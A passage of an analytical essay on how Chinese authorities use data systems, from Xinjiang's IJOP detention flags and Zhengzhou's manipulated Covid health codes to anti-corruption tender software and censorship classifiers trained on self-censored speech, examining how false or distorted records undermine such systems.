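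The table has no row for people whom officials investigated and cleared. Even if all 419 people missing from the table had been cleared, they would be fewer than one in fifty of those flagged. The table records outcomes for 18,485 people, excluding those officials couldn't detain for the time being, and officials sent 89 per cent of these 18,485 to the camps or into criminal detention.

The outcome also depended on the prefecture. Hotan criminally detained 542 of the 3,282 people flagged there, about one in six, while Kashgar recorded no criminal detentions among its 16,354 flagged people. The share sent to education and training ranged from 28 per cent in Kezhou to 75 per cent in Hotan. The people flagged may have differed from place to place, but gaps this large suggest that local officials also applied different standards.

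The bulletin lists six problems that officials met when they tried to check the names:

1. Some people had long lived elsewhere, had moved their household registration or had left.
2. Some phones weren't registered under real names, and some people didn't match their identification.
3. Some people were using other people's documents.
4. Some of the people flagged were dead, but others were still using their documents.
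5. Public officials, university students and similar people were "difficult to handle".
6. Some people were unknown and impossible to check.

The party leadership saw danger in this list, though a records office would probably take much of it as a sign that its data needed cleaning. The leadership called people and clues that were hard to check "risks within risks, hidden dangers in hidden dangers", and told the prefectures to put special effort into them. If a flagged person turned out to be dead or not to exist, or if nobody knew where he was, officials had to start a search.

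### Suspicion that cannot be ruled out

The other bulletins apply the same reasoning to people officials could find. *Bulletin No. 20* (2017) describes a search through 1,869,310 Uyghur users of Kuai Ya, a file-sharing app known in English as Zapya. The platform picked out 40,557 who had what the bulletin calls harmful tags. They include unauthorised imams, their associates, and 1,597 people who had closed phone accounts more than three times. Only 32 entries concern members of terrorist organisations. Local officials had to check all 40,557, and if they could not yet "eliminate suspicion" of someone, they had to put that person into "concentrated training".

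*Bulletin No. 2* (2017) sets a similar rule for people with foreign papers. If officials couldn't rule out terrorism, they had to deport anyone who had given up Chinese citizenship and send anyone who still had it to concentrated education. The platform had found 637 people with foreign nationality who had entered China in the past year or so. It could locate only 75 inside the country, and the bulletin attributes the uncertainty about the other 562 to "multiple identities and other issues". *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) concerns 4,122 people who had opened and closed phone accounts at least three times with the same identity card. Local officials had to investigate each of them and report on detentions within three days.

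It can be reasonable to suspect somebody who can't be found, since a person planning an attack may well hide. But if failing to find people is a reason to suspect them more, finding them has to be a reason to suspect them less. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 flagged people are dangerous. Officials can't trace 250 of them, and 50 of those are dangerous, or one in five. The other 50 dangerous people are among the 750 whom officials did trace, or one in fifteen. In southern Xinjiang, officials treated the people they couldn't trace as a special danger and sent most of those they did trace to camps. Neither result seems to have counted in a person's favour, whereas the KGB at least required its stations to report when they had found nothing.

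A rule like this also keeps a system from learning whether its flags were right. Suppose that a platform flags 1,000 people and officials detain 900 because they can't rule out suspicion. Whether 5 or 500 of them were planning violence, the police database contains the same 900 detentions, and software that treats a detention as proof that the flag was right will calculate that it was right 90 per cent of the time. Waiting doesn't help, because a detained person can't carry out an attack whether or not she meant to.

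The platform's failure to flag an attacker is much easier to notice than its flagging of a harmless person, because everyone will know about the failure if he sets off a bomb. The police then have a reason to add warning signs, but they never see an equally clear reason to remove one. Xinjiang's officials reasoned similarly in 2009 and 2014, when they blamed the violence on too little surveillance. If the list of suspicious behaviour grows after each attack and never shrinks, it will eventually cover many harmless people, even if everyone who maintains it is honest.

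Flags were not necessarily permanent. The app offers officers innocent explanations, such as a new refrigerator, and *Bulletin No. 14* lets public officials with no problem clear things up with their employers and sign a guarantee. Kang found emails in which Landasoft's engineers hurried to fix a software bug so that hundreds of people wrongly classed as high-risk could go free. But it is hard to see how an ordinary villager could have shown that the program was wrong about her when it had worked as designed.

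### The reasons on the Aksu list

Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) examines a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the four prefectures in *Bulletin No. 14*. An anonymous source passed it to Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. The spreadsheet gives each person's date of detention and usually a sentence or two about the reason. Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 of the names as those of close relatives.

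One woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, was on the list for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry recorded four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, with their length to the second. Human Rights Watch dialled the number and reached Ms. T's sister. Nothing suggests that the platform made a mistake about the calls. Better data would not have helped Ms. T, because somebody had decided that calls from abroad were a sign of danger.

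Other people were on the list because they had repeatedly switched off their phones or because they were born after the 1980s. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, and another hadn't paid rent on his land. One woman had gone to Kashgar once and spent a night in Hotan once, both in 2013. Officials detained one man because "suspicion [of him] cannot be eliminated". That phrase closely matches the wording of the bulletins, which suggests that local officials followed them.

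About 10 per cent of the entries mention terrorism or extremism. Roughly four fifths of the people in those entries were relatives of someone else under suspicion. The other fifth, about 2 per cent of the whole list, had downloaded or shared forbidden material themselves, and the authorities didn't accuse even them of committing or plotting violence.

The list covers only one part of one prefecture and includes only people whom officials detained, so it doesn't show how many others they investigated and left alone. The written reasons may also be false. An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that at first his colleagues arrested people who had spread terrorist videos, taken part in riots or given money to a banned group. Later, he said, every area had an arrest quota, and they picked up drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them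 of being extremists. Kang found six other former officers and administrators who described quotas. A classifier trained on these records to identify extremists would have learned to flag people for behaviour such as drunkenness.

### Officials who let people go

In February 2017 Chen Quanguo, the party secretary of Xinjiang, ordered officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up". The China Project's *Rare leaked documents detail China’s abuse of Muslims in Xinjiang* (2019) summarises the Xinjiang Papers, internal documents that a member of the Chinese political establishment leaked to the New York Times. The papers include the case of Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand, a county in southern Xinjiang.

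Wang had orders to deliver economic growth as well as security. He quietly released more than 7,000 of about 20,000 detainees, according to Quartz. The party stripped him of power and investigated him. Its charges, quoted by Business Insider, include that he "refused" to carry out Chen's order. The party then sent officials across Xinjiang reports that portrayed him as corrupt, along with a signed confession.

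In the confession, which NDTV quotes, Wang said he had feared that "rounding up so many people would knowingly fan conflict and deepen resentment". He probably signed it under coercion, so it is poor evidence of what he thought. But it does show that the party's leaders had come across the argument that mass detention might make Xinjiang less stable, so they can't have failed to act on it merely because nobody dared to tell them.

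The releases also gave the police a chance to test the flags. If they had followed 7,000 freed people for a year and counted how many turned to violence, they would have had some of the evidence that is lost when people are detained. Wang didn't choose them at random, so the test would have been imperfect but still useful. His punishment gave other officials a strong reason not to release detainees.

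Wang was one of many. ThePrint, also drawing on the New York Times, reports that there were more than 12,000 investigations and that the party punished thousands of officials for resisting the crackdown or showing too little zeal. An officer who detained a harmless person ran no comparable risk, so an officer who was unsure about someone would probably detain them even if he had never heard of the bulletins.

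Police were also told that "computers cannot lie" and that the people on the IJOP's lists were "absolutely correct", Abliz told Kang. But a former officer who compared faces with identity cards knew that the cameras often misidentified people. When the platform flagged Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist who had visited her parents in Kazakhstan, her boss first thought it was a mistake, because he knew her to be a good person. Then he found her name in the IJOP, deferred to it, and told her that she would end up in the camps.

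Zealous officers could be flagged too. In 2018 a civil servant named Liu Yuliang, too frightened to refuse, helped detain a young policeman who had forced many people into the camps before he was flagged himself.

By about mid-2018, some officials had found a safer way to resist. The official who described the quotas said he and his colleagues now rarely marked anyone as suspicious. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they visited him and asked whether he had been working in the fields and hadn't gone anywhere. When he said yes, they entered that answer and closed the mission. The official attributed this to conscience or tiredness, and said there were too many missions to do them all properly.

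These answers spared people from the camps, but they were no more reliable than the accusations of extremism a year earlier. False reports first made the population look more dangerous than it was, and later may have hidden some real threats. Software that learned from both sets of reports might wrongly attribute the change to the success of the detentions. This is one official's account, and Human Rights Watch doesn't know how common the practice was. It is believable because he could complete a task just as well with an invented harmless answer as with a true one.

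### Was mass detention the goal?

The Chinese government gives a different account. Its embassy in London told the Guardian that there were no detention camps, only vocational training centres to prevent terrorism, where people learned Mandarin, law and job skills and could go home regularly. It said there had been thousands of terrorist incidents between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the three years since the measures began. In 2025 the Xinjiang government told Kang that it uses surveillance to fight terrorism and crime, respects people's rights and doesn't target any ethnic group, and that Western countries use such technology too.

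The violence before 2016 was real, though outsiders can't verify the totals because the government controls information about it. The claim about the centres conflicts with the leaked manual for running them, which ICIJ also published. Under the manual, staff must double-lock dormitory doors, prevent escapes and keep people for at least a year. Former inmates have described torture. Even if there were no attacks for three years, that wouldn't show that the platform picked the right people, because detaining a large part of the population at random could have the same effect.

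Perhaps nobody was very concerned about picking the right people. On this view, the party had already decided to break a whole people's attachment to its religion and identity, and it used the IJOP to supply names. A good deal of evidence supports this. Chen's order and the quotas both pushed officials to detain large numbers of people. Police files that ICIJ helped to publish show that the state interned more than 12 per cent of adults in Konasheher county, in Kashgar prefecture, and police in some southern villages reportedly had orders to take nearly 40 per cent. Human Rights Watch concluded from the app that gathering information to counter genuine terrorism was not a central goal. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that the apparent randomness was useful because people who don't know what will get them detained are afraid of doing anything.

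If that was the goal, the party would not have seen a harmless person in a camp as an error. The platform was aligned in the narrow sense that it served the party, and it was a catastrophe for the people it flagged. More accurate software might have helped some of them, but only if the party had wanted to let them go.

A government that really feared terrorism could also have accepted a huge number of false positives. Abliz said that officials thought it better to seize thousands of innocent people than to let one criminal escape. Someone who considers missing an attacker 1,000 times worse than detaining an innocent person should detain anybody whose chance of being an attacker is above about 0.1 per cent. But applying even this brutal threshold requires knowing whose chance is above it, which the government could not learn from the IJOP's records.

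Indifference to accuracy is only part of the explanation. The party seems to have wanted both a very large number of detainees and some means of sorting the population by loyalty. *Bulletin No. 14* tells officials to match the treatment to the danger, from surveillance up to criminal detention, and to collect evidence for the courts. Landasoft's engineers would have had no reason to hurry to fix their bug if it hadn't mattered which Uyghurs were flagged. The party could also have detained people village by village without tracking phones and electricity meters.

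The scale of the detentions was therefore a result of policy, not of a malfunctioning computer. The system's failure was in how it sorted people. The party had built it to identify who was dangerous, but punished officials who released people and gave officers points for finishing tasks. By 2018 at least some officers were entering whatever would close the case. An invented report that a missing man was working in his fields would have been useless even to a ruler who cared nothing for Uyghurs.

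### The platform since 2020

Human Rights Watch found government reports from 2018 and 2019 in which officials also used IJOP data to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, to choose model party members, and to select workers for transfer to factories in other parts of China. So a false answer from a rushed home visit could affect whether a family received help. In January 2020 a procurement document described an IJOP that CETC had built for 281 million yuan (about $43 million) in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims.

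More recent evidence mostly concerns equipment. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) uses government and company records to trace purchases of surveillance technology in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. She finds the same surveillance architecture in all four. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, say the study draws on more than 300,000 procurement records. An earlier analysis by C4ADS (2026) found references to American and Taiwanese technology in 2024 and 2025 Xinjiang government documents about data centres. Liu, the former civil servant, who left in 2024, told Kang that every city in China was copying the Xinjiang model.

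Purchase records are good evidence of what a government is buying, since officials write them to get equipment, not to please a superior. They can't show how an officer responds to a mission or what happens to the person he visits. The most detailed evidence on those questions still dates from 2017 to 2019, and newer documents may be hard to obtain. An Associated Press report in the Macau Daily Times cites four people in contact with Xinjiang government employees, who said the government began deleting data, destroying documents and tightening its control of information after the leaks of November 2019.

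## Local officials in control of health codes and anti-corruption software

Officers in Xinjiang could type a false answer into the IJOP, but they had no say in how the platform worked. Officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province in central China, had more control over their software. In June 2022 they used an app for containing Covid-19 to stop bank customers from protesting in the city. Elsewhere in China, local governments had tried out a program that searched for corrupt officials, and some of those governments switched it off.

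### How a health code turned red

Early in the pandemic, people in China began to need a health code, a coloured QR code on their phones, to board a train or enter a public building. Green allowed free movement, yellow meant a week of isolation, and red meant two weeks of quarantine. People with a yellow or red code needed several negative tests to turn it green again. Thornton notes in *Grid Meets Web* that no law clearly obliged anyone to download the app, but few people could get by without it.

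On 4 February 2020, a district government in Hangzhou called in programmers from Alibaba and other companies to build one of the first health codes. They had a three-colour version the next day, and the whole city could use it about a week later.

The software worked out each person's colour from her own answers and from location data, which came from public transport, phone masts and the QR codes she scanned at entrances. Local governments added their own data, such as the number of confirmed cases in an area, and could change the rules. In Suzhou, officials had Alibaba's engineers modify the algorithm so that they could track "key populations". They marked the city's 8 million migrant workers as provisionally safe, a status they could easily revoke. When a Chinese news outlet tried in 2022 to find out what turned a code yellow, it found no clear rules that applied from one place to another.

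A red code was supposed to mean a high risk of infection, but the phone's owner saw only the colour and couldn't tell whether the software had calculated it or an official had chosen it.

### The depositors in Zhengzhou

In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan stopped letting customers withdraw their savings and blamed "system maintenance". The customers found out that police were investigating the banks' owner, and in late May some protested outside the banking regulator's office in Zhengzhou. In June more set out for the city. When some who came by train scanned the code at the station exit, their health codes turned red and they couldn't leave.

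The city's discipline inspectors, who investigate misconduct by officials, later established who was responsible. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* gives their findings:

| Person | Position | Part in the affair | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of social governance at the city's epidemic command centre | Took the decision | Lost his party and government posts |
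| Zhang Linlin | Deputy to Feng Xianbin | Took the decision | Serious warning and demotion |
| Chen Chong | Official for social stability and health codes | Carried it out | Serious demerit |
| Zhao Yong | Official for social stability and health codes | Carried it out | Demerit |
| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of a city data company | Carried it out | Demerit |

They arranged for the customers' codes to turn red if anyone scanned them in Henan. The change affected 1,317 people, of whom only 446 had arrived in the province and scanned a code there. The other 871 were elsewhere.

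The depositors complained online and to journalists. *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reported the accusation abroad on 15 June. Local officials offered several explanations. Global Times, a state newspaper, reported that staff in Henan had suggested the database contained errors, and staff on the city's hotline told the paper that the red codes had not come from the city level. According to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov’t Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022), officials in one district said that only people who had failed to report their arrival three days in advance got a red code, which couldn't explain the codes of people who had never arrived.

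The depositors were numerous and in touch with one another, so they could see through these explanations. If, hypothetically, one traveller in a hundred had a red code for medical reasons, the chance that three depositors from different provinces all had one by coincidence would be one in a million. A depositor who didn't know any others might have believed the story about the database. If the officials had targeted a dozen unconnected critics instead, the public might never have heard about it.

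The inspectors opened their investigation on 17 June and announced the punishments five days later. By then even Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator, had warned that misusing health codes could undermine the effort against Covid. Lawyers told Sixth Tone that the punishments did not settle who was liable for invading the depositors' privacy. *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022) reports that some depositors' codes turned red again in early July. If officials were behind this too, the punishments had not deterred them for long.

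The officials may not have been defying Beijing. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that Beijing also evaluates local officials on how well they prevent protests and petitions. Feng Xianbin worked at the epidemic command centre, but he was also a senior member of the city's political and legal affairs commission, the party body that oversees the police and courts. He may have served one of Beijing's goals, public order, by damaging a tool that Beijing needed for another. The inspectors named nobody above him, so we don't know whether anyone had asked him to do it.

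Whatever his motive, the red codes were false health data. A model trained on them to predict who was likely to spread the virus would have treated having an account at a rural bank as a risk factor. The officials overrode the result after the software had calculated it, so better tests or more accurate location data would not have helped.

### Strict enforcement and a sudden reversal

Officials in many other places also quarantined too many people, though usually for a different reason. Under the zero-Covid policy, China tried to stamp out every outbreak, and local officials faced sanctions if they seemed to be "lying flat", or not trying hard enough. The more contagious Omicron variant made their task much harder. In mid-October 2022, around the time of the Twentieth Party Congress, the *People's Daily* published a series of editorials warning local officials against relaxing. Many tightened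 controls further, and Thornton describes them as intervening before close contacts had occurred.

That month a protester hung banners attacking the "dictator" from a bridge in Beijing. In November people in several cities protested the lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which let them avoid writing anything forbidden. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of restrictions since the pandemic began. Officials who had spoken of a "people's war" against the virus now emphasised that it had weakened. Meanwhile, the authorities detained or put pressure on some protesters.

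Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash". In their account, the authorities made the health codes so sensitive that they confined many harmless people, resentment built up, and Beijing then loosened the controls all at once. They also argue that officials exaggerate threats in their reports when leaders ask for vigilance, and play down unrest when leaders ask for stability. In 2022 Beijing was asking for both. An official who obeyed would have overstated both the threat from the virus and the public's contentment, and each error would have made the policy look better.

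Some evidence suggests that Beijing lacked information. The codes were so poorly connected that people spoke of "one person, six codes". At the end of March 2020, users could reach only seven provincial codes through the national platform's WeChat program. Qi Tongjun, a data official in Hangzhou, said that local departments were unwilling to share their data because it gave them power. Early opinion research was also reassuring, with more than 90 per cent of nearly 6,000 people in a 2020 survey expressing high confidence in the codes. Some respondents may have been hiding their doubts, but the codes had just allowed many people to go back to work, so the confidence may well have been real at the time.

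Bad information doesn't explain the strictness very well, though. Beijing had demanded strictness in its own newspaper. An official could lose his job for letting an outbreak spread, whereas quarantining a thousand healthy people complied with the policy. Even if every infection report had been accurate, officials would have had the same reasons to be too strict. This looks more like a specification failure, in which the target was zero infections although the leadership also cared about the economy and public order.

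False reports may have done more to make the reversal abrupt. If officials had reported the anger honestly in the summer, the government could have loosened its controls in stages. But the leaders may have known about the anger and waited until the party congress was over. Nobody outside the leadership knows what officials were telling it that autumn, and the protests, the economic strain and the new variant would each have been visible even without honest reports.

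Some local governments kept the power that health codes had given them. In March 2023 the city of Wuxi deleted a billion pieces of health-code data in front of an auditor and a notary, but few places followed its example. Shanghai kept most of its app's functions, and Guangdong introduced a new residence code that people could use to enter libraries and hospitals. Thornton warns that officials could also use the residence code to keep unwanted groups out of public places.

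### A program that searched for corrupt officials

Almost everything the public knows about Zero Trust comes from one 2019 article in the South China Morning Post, *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the system with the Communist Party's internal discipline bodies, and the researchers nicknamed it Zero Trust.

The program could draw on more than 150 government databases. It linked officials to their relatives and friends and looked for suspicious combinations of events, such as a jump in an official's savings around the time a friend bid for a government contract. It then calculated the probability that the official was corrupt and alerted the authorities if it passed a set level. Discipline inspectors had trained the program by marking what looked suspicious in old data. It could also check one source against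 another. If a village had received money for a road, for instance, the program could check satellite images to see whether the road existed.

The program was a promising independent channel because officials could invent figures for one database but would find it much harder to make them agree with land records, bank accounts and satellite images. However, it needed data from the officials it was checking. A discipline official in Xiushui county, Jiangxi province, said that no government officials had been willing to hand over their data, although they usually did so "with a bit of pressure".

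Zero Trust helped catch 8,721 officials between 2012 and 2019 for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism, according to the article. Most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, all fairly poor and far from the centres of power. One researcher said this was meant to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats.

Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, stopped using the anti-corruption software. A researcher suggested they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". Zhang Yi, a discipline official in Ningxiang, also in Hunan, said his agency was one of the few still running the program and was under enormous pressure. Officials elsewhere questioned the program's right to search sensitive databases, since no law authorised it to.

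The article doesn't establish that corrupt officials shut the program down because it was about to expose them, though they had a motive. Zhang is the only person in the article who speaks about the program under his own name, and the local governments didn't answer the newspaper's questions. The researchers who described the resistance had helped to build the program, so they had a reason to blame its users. One of them admitted that it was bad at explaining how it reached its conclusions, which is a legitimate reason to stop using it. A county might also have stopped because the program was expensive or raised too many false alarms.

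The total of 8,721 is hard to interpret too. The article doesn't report how many alarms were false or how many of these officials inspectors would have caught anyway. It reports that the party disciplined more than 1.4 million people across China over roughly the same period. The trial took place in about 1 per cent of the country's counties and cities and accounts for about 0.6 per cent of those punished. These poor counties may have had fewer officials than average, but the total alone is no evidence that the program caught more people than ordinary inspectors did.

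Later accounts sound more certain than the original report. U4's *Unlocking AI’s potential in anti-corruption* (2025), a blog post from a Norwegian anti-corruption centre, says that the programme was "ultimately discontinued to avoid large-scale resistance". The newspaper reported that the trial was kept small to avoid resistance, and that some places were still using the program. U4 also compares the 8,700 officials with a national payroll of more than 60 million, although the program ran in only 30 places. The post offers no new evidence about what happened after 2019.

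### Software that reads public tenders

The party's leadership has since become more enthusiastic about such software. In March 2025 discipline inspectors in Suihua, in the north-east, used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to check old-age subsidies and found that three dead people were still receiving them, according to a commentary by RSIS, a Singapore research school. The party's top anti-corruption commission made AI and big data a priority for 2026 (Yang, 2026, *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*).

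Most of the effort goes into public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts. On 10 February 2026, eight national agencies issued guidelines listing 20 uses for AI, covering every stage of a tender. According to *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding to Boost Fairness* (Zhu, 2026), selected provinces and cities must start on the most important uses in 2026, and the whole country by the end of 2027.

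Anti-corruption software helped inspectors uncover a corrupt tender in Jiangshan, a small city in Zhejiang province. Twenty-six companies had bid for a street-lighting project. Years later, inspectors ran the records through a new system, which issued warnings about biased judges and collusion because the winner had unremarkable qualifications but scores far above average. According to 吕 (2026), *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜*, the inspectors then found that the company's owner had paid 500,000 yuan to influence the tender through an official named Feng Jiang, who had thought nobody would ever know. In November 2025 a court sentenced Feng Jiang to two and a half years in prison.

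The best-known system is in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. The office that runs the city's tenders built it in 2024 with the AI company iFLYTEK and trained it on laws, regulations and past tenders.

First, it reads tender documents, in which a public body sets out what it wants to buy and who may bid. An official can rig a tender at this stage by adding a condition that only one company meets. According to Xinhua's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province* (2026), the system checked about 36,000 of these documents from the start of 2025 to June 2026 and flagged 3,264 questionable clauses, or roughly one for every eleven documents.

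The system also compares companies' bids with one another, because companies that secretly work together often write their bids together. In two supposedly independent bids for a sewer project, it found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typing errors. Local officials say such alerts have helped police solve 324 cases of collusion. 凤凰网's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026) adds that the system had examined more than 200,000 bids by June 2026. The 324 cases don't measure how many officials were corrupt, because companies can collude without an official's help.

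All these figures come from the people who run the system or from the local government, and both want it to look successful. Xinhua reports that experts reviewed 657 projects and unanimously accepted the system's findings in 91.17 per cent of them, or 599 projects. At least one expert apparently disagreed on the other 58. But if the experts see the system's answer before forming their own opinion, some will go along with it. As with the pollution satellites, only random checks of unflagged cases could show what the system missed.

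### Who chooses the warning signs and who can ignore them

The government has several systems with different owners. In Hefei, the office that runs the tenders also helped to build the software that checks them. The same is true in Guangzhou, where the trading group that operates the market reports that its software is 95 per cent accurate after 4,100 projects (陈, *广州招投标系统有了“智慧大脑”*, 2026). In the customs service, the software belongs to a team of inspectors from the top anti-corruption commission who are stationed there. China Newsweek's *整治招投标领域腐败，中央纪委出手了* (2026) reports that this team built 65 screening models covering 25 points in the tender process. The inspectors have less reason to overlook misconduct in the customs service than a trading office has to overlook its own.

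Whoever chooses the warning signs decides which kinds of corruption the software can find. A program that looks for typing errors shared between bids will catch careless companies, but it won't detect an official who tells a friend by phone what price to bid. If an official hands out a contract without a tender, the program has no bids to check.

Software that learns from past cases has a related problem, even in democracies. U4 describes a Brazilian program called Mara, which ranks civil servants by how likely they are to be corrupt. It learned only from people the authorities had caught and punished, so it may focus on agencies with good internal controls, where more people get caught, and overlook those where nobody checks.

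Most of the people in the published cases held junior posts. They include a village bookkeeper, the deputy director of a nursing home and Feng Jiang. One exception, mentioned by 凤凰网, is Yao Qian, a department head at China's securities regulator who took 2,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether. Another is Li Yong, the former general manager of a national oil company, who was already under investigation when data analysis helped to uncover his overseas dealings. We can't tell whether the software is aimed at small offenders or whether small offenders are more common. But no published case begins with a local system flagging the leaders of the place that runs it.

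People also decide what happens after an alert. In Jingmen, Hubei province, 43 models flagged more than 3,900 suspicious records, which produced 85 leads about possible wrongdoing, or about one for every 46 records, according to a Chinese article that Cowhig (2026) translated in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*. Most of the other records were probably harmless, but someone had to decide which ones were, and an official who wanted to protect a colleague could have dismissed a real lead along with them.

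Guo Tao, an AI specialist whom 吕 interviewed, insists that alerts are only clues and that humans must make the final judgement. Zhang Yi said the same about Zero Trust. This protects people from false accusations, but it also matters which humans decide. In Zhengzhou, people overrode the software to produce the false red codes. One of Zero Trust's developers saw it as an advantage that a superior could phone an official under suspicion and steer him away from bigger mistakes, but the same call could warn a thief to hide the money. Guo also wants systems to record how each alert came about so that people can check it. If the record also showed who dismissed the alert and why, and that person couldn't alter it, suppressing a lead would be much riskier.

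### Information the centre never had

There is a good case that higher authorities can learn things from this software that they couldn't have known before. Wang Conghu, a professor at Renmin University who has studied public procurement for more than twenty years, told 凤凰网 that paper bids for large projects sometimes filled a truck. Nobody could compare thousands of them, so inspectors depended on complaints. In Jiangshan, the evidence had been in the files for years, and the system found it without needing an official to report it.

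Old records are especially useful because the people who wrote them didn't expect software to compare them. A company that copied a rival's typing errors in 2021 can't correct them now. At least four provincial-level governments are re-examining old projects. Shanghai has checked 12,000 since May 2026, and Anhui has ordered a review of every construction project since 2021.

This advantage will shrink with time. 吕 expects bidders to keep changing their methods as models learn to recognise the old ones. Two colluding companies could ask a language model to write each bid in a different style, which would remove the shared errors. The software also can't detect records that are consistently false, such as the land payments in Nanning. Honest officials may adapt as well. Wang has noticed that some who run tenders now hesitate even to hold normal meetings with companies, so they may learn less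 about what they are buying.

It also matters how high in the government the information goes. The province owned the system that exposed Feng Jiang, but the city's own inspectors ran the search and followed the lead. A province that owns the software can see whether a city is using it, whereas a county could apparently just stop using Zero Trust.

From the end of 2027 the national guidelines should make it harder for a county to drop such software, but the county could still keep it running and do little with the results. 王 and 李 (2026) warn in *数智赋能纪检监察监督的现实困境与优化路径* that digital tools in discipline work can end up "suspended" above the organisation, with little effect on what it does. If a county dismisses its alerts, its statistics will look much like those of an honest county where the software found nothing. Beijing could tell the two apart by sending inspectors from another province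 to reopen a random sample of dismissed alerts.

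## Censorship software trained on self-censored speech

Censorship software learns to recognise forbidden opinions from posts on Chinese social media. Many people who post there choose their words carefully or keep quiet because they expect software to read what they write. Companies that rigged tenders in 2021, by contrast, didn't expect software to compare their bids.

Human reviewers used to do most of China's online censorship, reading posts and deleting the ones they considered politically harmful. By 2023 the country had 1.05 billion internet users, too many for reviewers to keep up with. Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law describes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) how WeChat, Weibo, Douyin and other platforms turned to classifiers that scan text, photos and videos in real time and can block a post before anyone sees it.

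The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the more a government represses, the worse its censorship software performs. Citizens who fear punishment avoid saying what they think, so their posts contain less of the information the software needs. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". In an earlier abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reprints, he called it the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", echoing Wintrobe's term.

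Suppose people on a platform have 50 ways of criticising their governor, from plain insults to puns on his name. While they feel safe, 1,000 of every 100,000 posts criticise him, so a training set of 100,000 posts contains each expression about 20 times. After the police arrest several critics, only 20 of every 100,000 posts criticise him, and they all use the same five puns. A classifier trained on these posts learns the five puns but has no examples of the other 45 expressions.

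This goes unnoticed in quiet times because the ordinary posts used to test the classifier contain the same five puns. Even software that called every post harmless would be right 99.98 per cent of the time. But if a dam bursts and angry people use all 50 expressions equally often, the classifier will recognise only a tenth of their posts. Collecting ten times as much data beforehand would have produced more copies of the five puns, whereas posts by emigrants on a foreign platform might have included most of the other 45 expressions.

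### Ten million Weibo posts

Yang's experiment found this pattern in real posts. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) writes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that Yang started with 10 million Weibo posts and scored their political sensitivity with a real model from an unnamed Chinese social media company.

The AI censored less accurately where there was already more censorship and repression, and its accuracy dropped further in political crises. More data of the same kind made hardly any difference. Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added Twitter posts on similar subjects by Chinese speakers, who could write more freely there.

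A censor can learn from speech that his own government has suppressed. One reader of Farrell's post compared this to an old joke in which communism conquers the world, but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist to learn what goods should cost. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts 2023) points out that data also flow the other way, since censored text from autocracies ends up in AI that companies in democracies build.

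Foreign posts have limits as training data. Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so uncensored Chinese is scarce. Law adds that people on Weibo use coded language that rarely appears on Western platforms, and that foreign workers hired to write sensitive posts wouldn't know it. He says that in academic simulations, outside data didn't fully make up for the bias. This is compatible with Farrell's account, because the Twitter posts could improve the software a lot and still leave it worse than software trained on free speech at home.

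Law advises Chinese dissidents on Western platforms to write plainly so that censors can't collect their coded language. This makes sense for puns that people still use inside China. But plain criticism also helps train a censor, and people may write it in a crisis, when they stop bothering with puns.

The tests in which Yang changed the training data are the most convincing part of the experiment. If adding Weibo posts barely helps and adding Twitter posts helps a lot, the original training data must lack a particular kind of speech. The link between repression and accuracy is harder to interpret, because heavily censored topics may be difficult to classify for other reasons, such as irony or references to that day's news.

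Accuracy also depends on who decides which posts are sensitive. If the company's model supplies the answers that a test counts as correct, the test can't reveal that model's own mistakes. Its developers presumably trained it on censored speech too, so the test might understate the problem.

The earlier abstract describes a crisis as a time "when people reveal their true preferences". Another reader of Farrell's post objected that this is far from generally accepted. Kuran's theory partly supports the objection, since people can also falsify their preferences in favour of an opposition that looks strong. But Yang's result doesn't require people to become honest in a crisis, because a classifier will fail if they merely start to write differently.

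The experiment simulates only the software, but a real platform also has people who can intervene. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law reports that discussion of "150 years old" surged on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed it. One man joked about immortality in a WeChat message to a colleague. The message stayed on his computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

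Nobody could have trained a classifier on jokes about the conversation before it happened. Presumably somebody added a few phrases to a list of banned words, which requires no training data. That works well for a joke with an obvious keyword, but less well when millions of people describe a lockdown in their own words or hold up blank sheets of paper, as protesters did in 2022. Yang's experiment therefore shows a weakness in the software, but it can't show how much of that weakness human censors could make up for.

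### A commercial censorship system

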